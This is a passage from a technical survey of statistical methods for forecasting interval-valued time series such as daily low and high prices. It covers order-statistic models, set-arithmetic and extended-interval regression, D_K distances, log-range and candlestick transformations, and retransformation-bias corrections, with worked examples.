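*Interval-valued time series models*, a 2016 paper by Lin and González-Rivera, treats each day's n trades as independent draws from that day's hidden distribution of prices. The low is the smallest draw and the high is the largest, so the low never exceeds the high and the model needs no truncation.

If the hidden distribution has density f and cumulative probability F, the joint density of the low and the high is

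n(n − 1) × [F(U) − F(L)]ⁿ⁻² × f(L) × f(U), for L ≤ U

Any of the n draws can be the smallest and any of the other n − 1 the largest. The remaining n − 2 must all fall between them, which explains the exponent. Beranger and colleagues extend the formula to other ranked values, such as the second smallest and second largest, which a single abnormal trade affects less.

If trade prices are normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected low and high are equally far from μ. The distance is 0.56σ for two trades, 1.54σ for ten, 2.04σ for thirty and 2.51σ for a hundred. The forecast range can therefore widen because of higher predicted volatility or a larger predicted number of trades.

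Three equations let the hidden distribution and the number of trades change from day to day:

μₜ = α₀ + terms in past lows, past highs and past trades

log σₜ² = β₀ + β₁ log R²ₜ₋₁ + β₂ log R²ₜ₋₂ + … + terms in past trades

log Tₜ = γ₀ + terms in past ranges and past trades

Here T is the expected number of trades beyond the two that any interval needs. The logarithms keep the variance and the number of trades positive without restricting the coefficients. The actual number of trades follows a negative binomial distribution, which describes counts whose variance can exceed their mean. Since tomorrow's number of trades, n, is unknown, the forecast low is the average of the expected lows over all possible n, weighted by the probability of each. The model calculates the forecast high the same way.

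### The fit to beef prices

The US Department of Agriculture publishes the low and high price, the weighted average price and the number of trades for each cut of beef. *Interval-valued time series models* uses 950 daily observations for one cut, from January 2010 to September 2013. Both bounds are returns relative to the previous day's weighted average price. The low return averaged −3.8% and the high return 6.3%, and the median day had 30 trades. A hidden distribution with a mean of 1.25% and a standard deviation of 2.5% would produce almost exactly these averages. The calculation is 1.25 ± 2.04 × 2.5, which gives −3.9% and 6.4%.

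In the estimated model, past ranges strongly affect volatility. If yesterday's range was twice as wide, today's σ is about a third larger, other things equal. Heavier trading a week earlier goes with slightly lower volatility. The number of trades follows a weekly pattern, and past ranges don't help predict it.

The fitted intervals covered 83.9% of the actual ones on average, and their efficiency rate was 76.5%. The paper calls this a very good fit, but the model explained only about 14% of the variation in the low and 32% of that in the high. The root mean squared errors were 3.32 percentage points for the low and 2.82 for the high, compared with standard deviations of 3.57 and 3.42. These figures also come from the data used to estimate the model's 46 parameters. The model fit about as well as the better of its six rivals.

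A smaller version, with one lag of the bounds in the equation for the mean, had nearly the same coverage (83.6%) and efficiency (75.7%). But its errors in the centre were correlated from day to day, so it missed a predictable pattern that the larger model captured with little effect on coverage or efficiency.

### Are a day's trades independent normal draws?

If the beef model's assumptions had held, the bounds would have been much easier to predict. The smallest and largest of 30 independent normal draws each have a standard deviation of about 0.5σ. With σ near 2.5, the typical error should be about 1.2 percentage points, less than half the actual errors. Larger values of σ on some days account for part of the difference. The rest suggests that the hidden distribution has heavier tails than the normal, or that news on a given day moves all of that day's trades together.

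The second problem is clearer in share indexes. For given values of μ and σ, the smallest and largest of n independent normal draws have a correlation of 0.47 if n is two and close to zero if n is thirty. The one-day error variances that Cheung and colleagues report for the FTSE 100 imply a correlation of about 0.77 between errors in the low and the high, which is more than any number of independent normal draws could produce.

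Prices within a trading day behave more like a random walk than like independent draws, because each trade starts from the last price. The expected range of a random walk with many small steps is about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the day's change, and dividing the day into more trades barely changes it. With independent draws, the expected range keeps growing, from 4.1σ for 30 trades to 6.5σ for 1,000. Independence is more plausible for beef, whose recorded sales are negotiated separately, than for a share that trades continuously.

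Lin and González-Rivera's *Extreme Returns and Intensity of Trading* shows that some dependence between trades is acceptable if the number of trades is large. But the dependence must be weak, which rules out a random walk because its dependence is strong.

*Interval-valued time series models* defends the normal assumption with extreme value theory, the study of the largest and smallest values in big samples. As the number of draws grows, the suitably rescaled maximum of normal draws approaches a Gumbel distribution, and so does the maximum of exponential, gamma or log-normal draws. But the rescaling differs between these distributions, so a forecaster who assumes the wrong one can still get the level and width of the interval wrong. Draws from heavy-tailed distributions such as Student's t lead to a different limit.

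The beef returns give some reason to doubt the assumption of normal draws. Their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, is 12.0 for the low and 19.6 for the high, compared with 5.4 for a Gumbel distribution. Changing volatility would also raise the kurtosis, so these figures alone don't disprove the assumption.

Assuming the wrong distribution does more harm here than in ordinary regression. Maximum likelihood with normal errors usually estimates a regression's mean consistently even when the errors are not normal, if the equation for the mean is right. But the density of the smallest and largest draws does not have the mathematical form this result requires.

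Very large numbers of trades are also a problem because, as *Constructing Likelihood Functions for Interval-valued Random Variables* points out, all intervals become similar when each summarizes many draws. With a constant σ, the standard deviation of the range is 17% of its average for 30 trades but 8% for 1,000. In the model, changes in σ must then account for almost all the variation in a busy share's range.

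Lin and González-Rivera acknowledge these drawbacks and propose a more flexible method. They first estimate the mean, the volatility and the expected number of trades, for example from closing returns. They then predict the low and the high from these estimates using nonparametric regression, which doesn't fix the shape of the curve in advance. This method fitted better than linear models on one-minute and five-minute returns for seven large American banks and technology companies in June 2017. But because it estimates a separate curve for each bound, it no longer guarantees that the low stays below the high, as Luo and González-Rivera note.

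### An estimator based on entropy

Buansing and colleagues do not assume a particular distribution. They divide each interval into five equally spaced points, so that [2, 10] becomes 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. With one lag, there are 25 ways to pair a point in yesterday's interval with a point in today's, and the method fits a regression for each pairing. It treats every coefficient and every error as a weighted average of possible values, with unknown probabilities as the weights. Among the probabilities that reproduce the data, it chooses those with the highest entropy, meaning those closest to uniform. The pairing with the highest overall entropy provides the slopes.

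Both bounds use these slopes. The forecast low adds the smallest intercept from all the regressions, and the forecast high adds the largest. With one lag, the forecast range is therefore

R̂ = (largest intercept − smallest intercept) + slope × yesterday's range

The first term is never negative, which makes crossings less likely. But a negative slope combined with a wide range yesterday could still produce a crossing, so the method does not guarantee the order of the bounds.

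Buansing and colleagues forecast S&P 500 returns up to five days ahead, using data from 2004 to 2015. Their errors in both bounds were significantly smaller than those of the centre and range method, whether or not its coefficients were constrained to be non-negative, except in one comparison at five days. The centre and range methods did better on most measures of coverage. Each model used only the latest 20 days, which put the centre and range methods at a disadvantage. From 2007 onwards, their equations had five lags, so least squares had to estimate six coefficients per equation from at most 20 observations. Buansing and colleagues' entropy estimator pulls its coefficients towards central values, which helps in such small samples, so its advantage may come from this shrinkage more than from its treatment of intervals.

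## Modelling the interval as a single object

The methods so far describe an interval by two linked numbers. Another group of models treats the interval as one object that the forecaster can add, subtract and multiply. A regression then needs only one equation, and each coefficient applies to both the centre and the range. Papers use different rules of arithmetic, and these rules determine whether the forecast lower bound can exceed the upper bound.

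### Interval arithmetic and the Hukuhara difference

Adding two intervals means adding their lower bounds and adding their upper bounds, so [12, 20] + [1, 3] = [13, 23]. The centres and ranges also add (16 + 2 = 18 and 8 + 2 = 10). Multiplying an interval by a number multiplies both bounds, and a negative number also swaps them, so −1 × [12, 20] = [−20, −12].

Subtracting an interval means adding −1 times that interval, which is why even a perfect forecast had a non-zero error under interval subtraction:

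[12, 20] − [12, 20] = [12, 20] + [−20, −12] = [−8, 8]

Subtracting an interval from itself cancels the centres but adds the ranges. This makes sense if each interval represents one unknown number, since two unknown numbers between 12 and 20 can differ by up to 8 in either direction. But it is useless for measuring change, because a series that stayed at [12, 20] every day would have a daily change of [−8, 8].

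The Hukuhara difference fixes this by defining subtraction as the inverse of addition. The difference A ⊖ B is the interval that gives A when added to B. For example, [12, 20] ⊖ [10, 15] = [2, 5], because [10, 15] + [2, 5] = [12, 20]. An interval minus itself is now [0, 0].

However, the Hukuhara difference exists only if A's range is at least as large as B's. Reversing the example gives a lower bound of 10 − 12 = −2 and an upper bound of 15 − 20 = −5, which is not an interval. The change from one day to the next is therefore undefined whenever the range shrinks, which happens on roughly half the days in a series whose range has no trend.

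Sorting the two numbers always gives a valid interval, in this case [−5, −2]. *An abelian way approach to study random extended intervals and their ARMA* (Guemdjo Kamdem, Sadefo Kamdem and Ogouyandjou, 2024) mentions this version for standard intervals. But adding the sorted negative no longer reverses addition. For example, [10, 15] + [2, 5] = [12, 20], but [12, 20] + [−5, −2] = [7, 18].

### Regression by set arithmetic

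The basic set-arithmetic regression predicts an interval Y from an interval X:

Y = bX + ε

The error ε is also an interval, and its average provides the intercepts. In terms of centres and ranges, the model is

C = bc + error centre, R = |b|r + error range

The absolute value appears because multiplying an interval by −2 doubles its range, just as multiplying by 2 does. Demand can therefore fall as temperature rises without the predicted lower bound exceeding the upper one.

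The error is an interval, so its range cannot be negative. *Extensions of linear regression models based on set arithmetic for interval data* (2012) enforces this in the fitting by requiring the residual Y ⊖ bX to exist for every observation. The residual exists only if bX is no wider than Y, so |b| cannot exceed the smallest ratio of Y's range to X's range in the data. As in Hao and Guo's model, the fit is a least-squares problem with linear inequality constraints.

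This restriction keeps each forecast's lower bound from exceeding its upper bound, because the forecast range is |b|r plus the average residual range, and neither term can be negative. Simulated futures are also valid if the forecaster draws the errors from the residual intervals, because the sum of two valid intervals is always valid.

The drawback is that a single observation can limit the slope. The paper's data include daily blood pressure ranges for 59 patients at a Spanish hospital. For two of them, the diastolic range is exactly 3/7 of the systolic range (30 against 70 and 57 against 133), and no patient has a smaller ratio. The slope for predicting diastolic from systolic pressure therefore cannot exceed 0.43. Ordinary least squares on the same data gives a slope of 0.44 for the centres and 0.25 for the ranges, so a single slope could not match both even without this limit. The paper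 finds its basic model, with pulse rate as a second predictor, too restrictive for these data.

Blanco-Fernández, Corral and González-Rodríguez had already relaxed the model in 2011 by giving the centre and the range separate slopes. Only the range slope then has to stay below 0.43, so the estimate of 0.25 is allowed. The 2012 extension also lets the predictor's centre affect the range and its range affect the centre.

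The limit is likely to cause more trouble in a long time series, because additional data can lower it but never raise it. When a model predicts today's interval from yesterday's, the slope cannot exceed the smallest ratio of any day's range to the previous day's. One fall from a range of 6 to a range of 1 limits the slope to 0.17, even if ranges usually persist much more strongly. The true slope always satisfies the limit if the model is exactly right, but few real series follow a model that closely.

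Sun and Li (2014), in *On linear regression for interval-valued data in KC (R)*, drop the requirement. They use whichever Hukuhara difference exists, actual minus fitted or fitted minus actual, so an error can make the interval narrower as well as wider. The half-range equation can then have a negative intercept and produce negative forecasts. They suggest rounding these up to zero, as projection does.

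They also give an upper limit for the probability of a negative forecast, which is the error variance divided by the square of the actual half-range. A forecast can be negative only if its error is larger than the actual half-range, and large errors are rare when the variance is small. The limit is loose, though. If the half-range is twice the standard deviation of the error, the limit is 25%, while normally distributed errors would produce negative forecasts only 2.3% of the time.

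Sun and Li compared their model with the constrained centre and range method on simulated data. In a simulation with two predictors, 200 observations and a true intercept of −5 for the half-range, the squared error in predicting the half-range was 23% of the half-range's variance with their model and 38% with the constrained method. The two methods had almost equal errors for the centre. In two other simulations, the constrained method appears to predict the centre about three times worse. The constraint cannot explain this, because it applies only to the range equation.

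### Extended intervals

The autoregressive conditional interval model, which Han, Hong and Wang introduced in 2012, changes the arithmetic instead of restricting the coefficients. It uses extended intervals, an idea that goes back to Kaucher in 1980. The left end of an extended interval may exceed the right, so [3, 1] is as acceptable as [1, 3].

Addition works as before. Subtraction treats the lower and upper bounds separately, as the Hukuhara difference does, but now the result always exists. Multiplying by a negative number no longer swaps the bounds, so −1 × [12, 20] = [−12, −20], and adding this to [12, 20] gives [0, 0]. These are the ordinary rules for pairs of numbers, and they make the set a vector space, a structure on which much of the theory of linear time-series models depends.

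This approach gives up the order constraint in return for workable algebra and the ability to use the level and the range together to estimate each coefficient. Tian and Qin (2025), in *Interval-Valued Time Series Classification Using D_K-Distance*, describe the 2012 model as "disregarding the relationship between upper and lower bounds".

In some pairs, either value can be the larger. Guemdjo Kamdem and colleagues suggest opening and closing prices, or morning and evening temperatures, where [20, 12] means that the day got colder. Bao, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Interval-valued Time Series Modeling with Machine Learning*, use a husband's and a wife's income. These examples are good reasons to use extended intervals for such pairs, but not for a daily low and high, because a low above the high has no meaning.

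### The D_K distance

To fit an interval model, the forecaster needs a measure of how far each fitted interval lies from the actual one. The Hausdorff distance is too coarse for some purposes. Guemdjo Kamdem and colleagues point out that it puts [0, 2] equally far from [5, 6] and [5, 7], although [5, 6] seems closer.

The D_K distance is a family of measures. If e_L and e_U are the errors in the lower and upper bounds, its square is

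D_K² = a × e_U² + c × e_L² − 2b × e_L × e_U

The three weights a, b and c form the kernel, K. For D_K to be zero only when both bounds are exactly right, a must be positive and ac must exceed b². When a = c, the formula separates into the centre and the half-range:

D_K² = 2(a − b) × (centre error)² + 2(a + b) × (half-range error)²

The table shows five kernels applied to the earlier forecast of [100, 105] when the actual interval is [99, 103]. The errors are 1.5 in the centre and 0.5 in the half-range.

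| a | b | c | What D_K² measures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | Squared centre error | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Squared range error | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Average squared error of the two bounds | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | Average squared error over all matching points of the intervals | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | Squared centre error plus 3 × squared half-range error | 3 |

The first kernel ignores the range, and the second ignores the centre. The third gives the distance D used earlier to score forecasts. The fourth compares every point in one interval, from the low to the high, with its counterpart in the other. It gives the half-range one third the weight of the centre, the same ratio that Giordani suggests.

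Guemdjo Kamdem and colleagues derive the fifth kernel, also from a weighted average over matching points. But with non-negative weights, such an average can never give the half-range more weight than the centre. Their example weighting function is negative near the middle of the interval, which breaks one of their own conditions. The distance is still valid, but it puts an unusually strong emphasis on the range.

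The formula for D_K contains only the errors in the two bounds. It therefore does not support Bao and colleagues' argument that D_K uses information from inside the interval that models of the two bounds neglect. The interior points of the fourth kernel follow from those bounds and add no data. The kernel does affect the weight given to errors in the centre and the range, which can change the estimates.

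No kernel adds a separate penalty for crossing. If the forecast low is 102, the forecast high is 100 and the actual range is 4, the forecast range of −2 enters D_K only as a range that is 6 too small.

### The autoregressive conditional interval model

With one lag, the model is

Yₜ = α₀ + β₀[−½, ½] + βYₜ₋₁ + error

Here α₀ shifts the whole interval, β₀ sets the intercept of the range, and β is the slope on yesterday's interval. Suppose α₀ = 5, β₀ = 2 and β = 0.7, and yesterday's interval was [12, 20]. Multiplying it by 0.7 gives [8.4, 14], adding 5 gives [13.4, 19], and adding the β₀ term, [−1, 1], gives a forecast of [12.4, 20]. The forecaster can add more lags and other interval predictors in the same way.

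Minimum-distance estimation chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of D_K² over all periods. Since D_K² is a quadratic function of the errors, this is a form of weighted least squares, without inequality constraints. *A Vector Autoregressive Moving Average Model for Interval-Valued Time Series Data* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2016) extends the model to several interval series that affect each other. In the paper's simulations, a two-stage estimator was more accurate than other minimum-distance estimators.

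Writing the model in terms of the centre and the range shows what the joint treatment assumes:

Cₜ = α₀ + βCₜ₋₁ + error, Rₜ = β₀ + βRₜ₋₁ + error

Both equations have the same slope, β. For a kernel with a = c, the estimate of β is a weighted average of the slopes from separate regressions on the centre and the half-range. Each slope is weighted by the variance of its variable multiplied by that variable's coefficient in D_K². If the two true slopes are equal, combining them makes the estimate more precise. When the centre and the half-range are independent and equally informative, the gain is the same as doubling the length of the series.

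If the slopes differ, the joint estimate fits neither equation. For share returns, the true slope could plausibly be 0 for the centre and 0.6 for the range. If the two have equal weights, the joint estimate is then about 0.3, which raises the squared error by 9% for the centre and 14% for the range. The forecaster can avoid this by splitting yesterday's interval into two predictors, [C, C] and [−R/2, R/2], each with its own slope. Blanco-Fernández and colleagues separated the slopes this way in set-arithmetic regression.

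Negative slopes create a particular risk of crossing. If prices tend to reverse, β might be −0.2. Set arithmetic would apply a slope of +0.2 to the range, but extended intervals keep the slope at −0.2. With β₀ = 2, a day with a range of 12 then gives a forecast range of 2 − 0.2 × 12 = −0.4. If β₀ and β are both non-negative and the observed intervals are valid, point forecasts from the one-lag model cannot cross. Adding other predictors can still make them cross, especially predictors measured as changes, whose ranges are often negative.

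### The threshold version

In a threshold model, the coefficients change when some variable passes a certain value, so a market can respond differently to rises and falls. *Threshold autoregressive models for interval-valued time series data* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to extended intervals and again estimates the coefficients by minimum distance. The error in the estimated threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of periods, while the errors in the other coefficients shrink at the slower, more usual rate of 1/√T.

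In simulations, Sun and colleagues' model gave more accurate forecasts than an existing threshold model for the centre and the half-range. In real data, they found that the Japanese, British and French share markets reacted asymmetrically to shocks from the American market, and that including this asymmetry improved forecasts outside the estimation period.

Thresholds can make crossing harder to notice, because one set of coefficients may produce crossings after a wide interval while the other always gives valid forecasts. The forecaster should therefore check each set separately, even if one rarely applies.

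### Oil, gas and carbon prices

A single oil price per month leaves out the range, as Huang, Sun and Wang show in *A New Two-Stage Approach with Boosting and Model Averaging for Interval-Valued Crude* with two months of prices for West Texas Intermediate, the American benchmark crude oil. In October 2008, the price had a centre of $76.61 a barrel and a range of $36.31. In November 2009, the centre was almost the same, at $77.99, but the range was only $5.42. He, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting crude oil price intervals and return volatility via autoregressive conditional interval*, apply the conditional interval model to the same monthly prices and argue that using the level and the range together improves both estimates and forecasts. According to Guemdjo Kamdem and colleagues, Lu and others (2022) found past ranges more useful than past levels for forecasting oil prices.

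Huang and colleagues take extended-interval differences of predictors such as share indexes to make them stationary, but model the centre and range of the oil price in separate equations. They select predictors step by step and then average the forecasts of several models. They state that their model guarantees the order of the bounds, but its equations do not, because the errors have a mean of zero and no lower limit, and ordinary least squares estimates the coefficients without restrictions.

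Their data suggest that crossings would be rare in point forecasts but not in simulations. From 2005 to 2017, the monthly range, as a fraction of the previous month's average price, had a mean of 0.12, a standard deviation of 0.07 and a minimum of 0.04. If a model explains half the variance of the range, its errors have a standard deviation of about 0.05. If those errors are normal, the simulated bounds cross 0.8% of the time when the forecast range is 0.12 and 11% when it is 0.06. These percentages are only rough because the ranges are strongly skewed.

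In *A Novel Hybrid Nonlinear Forecasting Model for Interval‐Valued Gas Prices* (2025), Bao, Hong and colleagues split natural gas price intervals into components that reflect long-term trends, events and short-term fluctuations. They forecast the components with methods that include the threshold interval model, an event study and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), then combine the results. The root mean squared error was 10.3% to 38.8% lower than that of the benchmark models. This gain comes from the whole procedure, so it does not show how much the interval treatment contributes.

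Extended intervals are useful in decomposition because the components don't have to satisfy the order constraint. If a month's price range of 8 is the sum of a trend range of 10 and a short-term fluctuation range of −2, the fluctuation's lower bound is above its upper bound, but the price interval is still valid. Only the combined forecast has to satisfy the constraint, and forecasting the components separately does not ensure that it will.

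By contrast, *A Novel Multi-Task Learning Framework for Interval-Valued Carbon Price Forecasting Using Online* (2025) treats the high and the low of European carbon prices as two related tasks for one neural network. The network learns shared features from daily futures prices between January 2021 and February 2024, energy prices, search data and 2,750 news articles, but predicts a separate daily return for each bound. The bounds can therefore cross when the forecaster converts the returns back to prices. For example, if the previous interval was [80, 82], a return of 1% for the low and −3% for the high gives a low of 80.80 and a high of 79.54. The network was more accurate at short horizons than networks trained on one bound at a time.

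The abstracts of the threshold, gas and carbon papers report gains in accuracy but do not mention crossed forecasts. Lower errors do not rule out crossed forecasts, since a slightly crossed forecast can be close to a narrow actual interval.

### Is it safe to drop the constraint?

The best argument for dropping the constraint is that differences, components and negative coefficients become easy to handle. The forecaster can difference a series without losing half the days, and one extreme observation no longer limits a slope as it can in set-arithmetic regression. Enforcing the constraint would also change almost nothing when ranges are large compared with the errors.

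*Study on the interval time series model* calls the crossing of the lower and upper bounds the main difficulty in modelling interval series. It notes that normal errors can still make a modelled half-range negative, and that Teles and Brito's space-time models keep the bounds in order in predictions but cannot do so in simulated data.

A crossed point forecast is also a sign that the model is wrong. The real range is never negative, so a model that correctly describes the average low and high would never produce one. If a linear interval model does, its linear form is wrong in that region, even if it fits well elsewhere.

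Extended intervals are therefore safest in intermediate calculations, followed by a check of the final low and high. If the low is above the high and the kernel has a = c, ordinary projection also gives the nearest valid interval in D_K distance. When D_K² gives positive weight to both the centre and the range, this repair never increases the forecast's D_K² error, because the earlier proof for squared errors also works for this distance.

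## Transforming lows, highs, opens and closes so that any forecast is valid

If a forecaster models the logarithm of the range, every forecast converts back to a positive range, so there is no need to restrict the coefficients or check at the end that the low is below the high. Similar transformations keep forecasts of opening prices, closing prices and daily mean temperatures between the low and the high.

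### Centre and log-range

The forecaster calculates the centre and log-range for each period and fits any suitable model to them. Exponentiating the forecast log-range gives the forecast range, half of which lies above the forecast centre and half below.

In the earlier example of straight trends, the forecast low and high crossed on day 7. The four observed ranges were 8, 6.5, 5 and 3.5, with natural logarithms of 2.08, 1.87, 1.61 and 1.25. A straight line fitted to these logarithms falls by about 0.27 a day and gives ranges of 2.8, 2.1 and 1.6 for days 5 to 7. With the same forecast centre of 21.5, the forecast for day 7 is [20.7, 22.3] instead of a low of 22 and a high of 21.

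Simulated future paths are valid too, because the forecaster adds the random errors before exponentiating. The coefficients can have any sign, so past changes in the centre can help predict the range. *The Econometric Analysis of Interval-Valued Time Series* (Luo, 2019) fits a VAR to the change in the centre and the log-range, using daily prices for the S&P 500 and Google from January 2009 to December 2015. For the S&P 500, the previous day's change in the centre has a coefficient of −0.011 in the log-range equation. A 10-point rise in the centre therefore makes the next day's forecast range about 11% narrower, other things equal.

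Taking logarithms also gives the few days with very wide ranges less influence on the least-squares fit. In Luo's S&P 500 data, the range has a skewness of 2.1 and a kurtosis of 11.3, while the log-range has 0.2 and 2.9, close to the normal distribution's 0 and 3. The model explained 40% of the variation in the log-range for the S&P 500 and 46% for Google, but only 11% and 3% of the variation in the change in the centre.

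Modelling the log-range keeps the low below the high, but not above zero. A cheap, volatile share with a forecast centre of 2 and a forecast range of 5 would have a forecast low of −0.5. Modelling the logarithm of the low, instead of the centre, prevents this.

### The four-part transformation for candlestick data

A candlestick chart shows the opening, high, low and closing price of each period. Wang, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Forecasting open-high-low-close data contained in candlestick chart*, replace these four prices with four numbers that can each take any real value:

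y₁ = log(low)

y₂ = log(high − low)

y₃ = log[p/(1 − p)], where p = (open − low)/(high − low)

y₄ = log[q/(1 − q)], where q = (close − low)/(high − low)

The variables p and q give the positions of the open and the close within the day's range, from 0 at the low to 1 at the high. The logit function, log[p/(1 − p)], maps the interval between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line.

Suppose a share opens at 101, reaches a high of 104 and a low of 100, and closes at 103. The log of the low is y₁ = log 100 = 4.605, and the log of the range is y₂ = log 4 = 1.386. The open is a quarter of the way up the range, so y₃ = log(0.25/0.75) = −1.099. The close is three quarters of the way up, so y₄ = log(0.75/0.25) = 1.099.

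The reverse formulas are

low = exp(y₁)

high = low + exp(y₂)

open = low + (high − low)/[1 + exp(−y₃)]

close = low + (high − low)/[1 + exp(−y₄)]

If a model forecasts (4.615, 1.5, 0, 0.5) for the next day, the low is exp(4.615) = 100.99. The range is exp(1.5) = 4.48, so the high is 105.47. A logit of 0 puts the open halfway up the range, at 103.23, and a logit of 0.5 puts the close 62% of the way up, at 103.78. Any other four numbers would also give a positive low, a high above the low, and an open and a close between the two.

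The transformation sets no upper limit on the high, so it suits prices but not a series such as relative humidity, which needs log-ratios.

### Tests on three Chinese series

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, the CSI 100 share index and the 50 ETF, a fund that tracks 50 large Shanghai shares. The data end in June 2019 and cover 3,269 to 4,243 trading days. For each forecast, they estimated a model on the latest 90 days. They used a VAR if all four transformed series were stationary, and an error-correction model if some were not but the series were cointegrated. They used the error-correction model for at least 97% of these 90-day windows.

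The table compares the one-day-ahead forecasts with the naive forecast, which repeats the previous day's four prices. It gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the price.

| Price | Moutai, model | Moutai, naive | CSI 100, model | CSI 100, naive | 50 ETF, model | 50 ETF, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.821 | 1.602 | 0.663 | 1.306 | 0.729 | 1.254 |
| High | 1.307 | 1.401 | 0.923 | 1.051 | 0.977 | 1.050 |
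| Low | 1.208 | 1.407 | 0.993 | 1.173 | 0.980 | 1.114 |
| Close | 1.654 | 1.488 | 1.354 | 1.220 | 1.349 | 1.205 |

Errors fell by 7% to 12% for the high and 12% to 15% for the low, and all these reductions were statistically significant. The overlap ratio also improved, for example from 0.414 to 0.447 for Moutai. But the error in the close was 11% to 12% higher than the naive forecast's for all three series.

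The large improvement in forecasts of the open is weak evidence for the method. The naive forecast is the previous day's open, which is a full trading day out of date by the time the market closes. Wang and colleagues did not test the obvious simple alternative, the previous close. The naive forecasts of the high and low have a similar weakness. If yesterday's prices ranged from 100 to 104 and closed at 104, trading will probably resume near 104, but the naive forecast is still [100, 104]. The model uses the close, which may account for part of its advantage.

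The naive forecast uses the latest price only for the close, and it predicts the close more accurately than the model does. Estimation error is one likely reason, since 90 days is a short window for a model with four equations. The transformation may also contribute. A linear model of raw prices can reproduce the naive forecast of the close by giving yesterday's close a weight of one and everything else zero. In the transformed data, yesterday's close is a non-linear combination of the low, the log-range and the logit of q. The obvious way to reproduce the naive forecast is then to forecast no change in all three, but this would probably give poor forecasts of the range and of the close's position within it.

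Wang and colleagues did not measure the same models' accuracy on raw prices, so their results do not show whether the transformation makes forecasts more or less accurate. Their examples do show that unconstrained forecasts can have negative lows, lows above highs, and opens and closes outside the range. The forecasts in those examples came from linear models fitted to 200 periods and covered the next 50. The accuracy tests cover forecasts only one to three days ahead, where such violations should be much rarer.

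Their simulations do not resolve the question either, because they generated the data from a VAR on the transformed values and then fitted the same model. The simulated prices also settle around a low of 1 and a high of 2, so the high is typically twice the low, a much wider gap than in normal trading.

*Convolutional neural network forecasting of European Union allowances futures* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies a transformation of this kind to European carbon prices from 2013 to 2020. A convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in its inputs, had an average error of 1.371% and an overlap ratio of 0.621, beating a VAR, an error-correction model and three other methods. This comparison is between forecasting models, so it does not isolate the effect of the transformation. *A structural VAR and VECM modeling method for open-high-low-close data* (Huang, Wang and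 Wang, 2024) again uses Moutai, the CSI 100 and the 50 ETF. Structural models allow variables to affect each other within the same period as well as with a delay.

### Retransformation bias

Exponentiating an unbiased forecast of the log-range gives a valid range, but one that is too low on average. This is because a positive error in the log-range raises the actual range more than an equal negative error lowers it. For example, if the error is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, the actual range is either 1.49 or 0.67 times the exponentiated forecast, which averages to 1.08 times the forecast.

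For a normally distributed error e with mean zero and variance v, the average factor is exp(v/2). To derive it, multiply the normal density by exp(e). The exponent becomes

e − e²/(2v) = v/2 − (e − v)²/(2v)

The second term on the right belongs to a normal density with mean v, which integrates to one, so only exp(v/2) remains.

With an error variance of 0.16, the factor is exp(0.08), or 1.083. Half of all errors are positive, so the exponentiated forecast is the median of the future range, about 8% below the mean. This variance is realistic, since the models in Luo's data leave a variance of about 0.16 unexplained for both the S&P 500 and Google, out of total log-range variances of 0.27 and 0.30.

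In the candlestick example, the median range is 4.48 and the mean is 4.85. The low has its own forecast, so replacing the median with the mean adds the whole difference of 0.37 to the high, raising it from 105.47 to 105.84. In a model of the centre and log-range, the same change would lower the low and raise the high by about 0.19 each.

Whether to correct the forecast depends on the score. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, and the median minimizes the expected absolute error. With a variance of 0.16, using the median instead of the mean raises the expected squared error of the range by 3.4%, and the reverse raises the expected absolute error by 2%. Wang and colleagues convert their forecasts back without a correction, which roughly suits their main score, the average absolute percentage error.

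A similar bias pulls the mean positions of the open and the close towards the middle of the range. If a forecast logit of 0.5 has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1.5, the median position is 0.62 but the mean is about 0.59. This mean has no simple formula, so the forecaster has to simulate the four parts, convert each simulation back to prices and average the results.

Quantiles need no correction, because exponentiating preserves the order of values. A prediction region for the centre and log-range therefore keeps its coverage when the forecaster converts it to lows and highs.

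### Testing the corrections

Luo compares three ways of correcting the range forecast. The first, which Guerrero proposed in 1993, multiplies the forecast by exp(v/2), where v is the estimated variance of the forecast error. The correction is exact if the errors are normal.

Duan's 1983 smearing method, which assumes no distribution, exponentiates the model's past errors (residuals) and multiplies the one-step-ahead forecast by the average of the results. Residuals of −0.4, 0 and 0.4, for instance, give factors of 0.67, 1 and 1.49, which average 1.05.

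The third method, the bootstrap, creates many artificial histories by drawing residuals at random. It re-estimates the model on each history, simulates future log-ranges and averages their exponentials. This also allows for errors in the estimated coefficients.

In Luo's simulations with normal errors and moderately persistent series, the uncorrected forecast had root mean squared errors 1% to 4% higher than the forecast with Guerrero's correction. But when the series were very persistent and the model was estimated from only 100 observations, the uncorrected forecast's errors were up to 25% lower. Luo attributes this to imprecise coefficients from the small sample and to the 100-period test, which contains few of the very wide ranges for which the correction helps. With 500 observations for estimation and 2,000 for testing, the corrected forecast had lower errors, as expected.

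The simulated log-range errors were also large, with a variance of 1, so the one-step correction factor was exp(0.5), or 1.65, compared with 1.08 for the two share series. A mistake in such a large factor can badly distort the forecast. The result is therefore a reason for caution with highly variable ranges and long horizons, but has little bearing on tomorrow's range for a share index.

Guerrero's correction did worse when the ranges followed an exponential distribution, with root mean squared errors 3% to 7% higher than the bootstrap's in one set of simulations. The logarithm of an exponential variable is skewed to the left, so the formula for normal errors overcorrects, multiplying the forecast by about 2.3 instead of the correct 1.8 or so. Smearing and the bootstrap performed almost identically.

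Luo tested the forecasts for the real data on 268 days from January 2016 to January 2017. The table shows the one-day-ahead results, in index points for the S&P 500 and in dollars for Google.

| Series | Correction | Root mean squared error of range | Mean absolute error of range | Mean distance error | Average of coverage and efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | None | 9.09 | 6.26 | 10.52 | 0.501 |
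| S&P 500 | Guerrero | 8.99 | 6.40 | 10.56 | 0.515 |
| S&P 500 | Smearing | 8.99 | 6.41 | 10.56 | 0.516 |
| S&P 500 | Bootstrap | 9.01 | 6.41 | 10.57 | 0.516 |
| Google | None | 5.53 | 3.62 | 6.30 | 0.526 |
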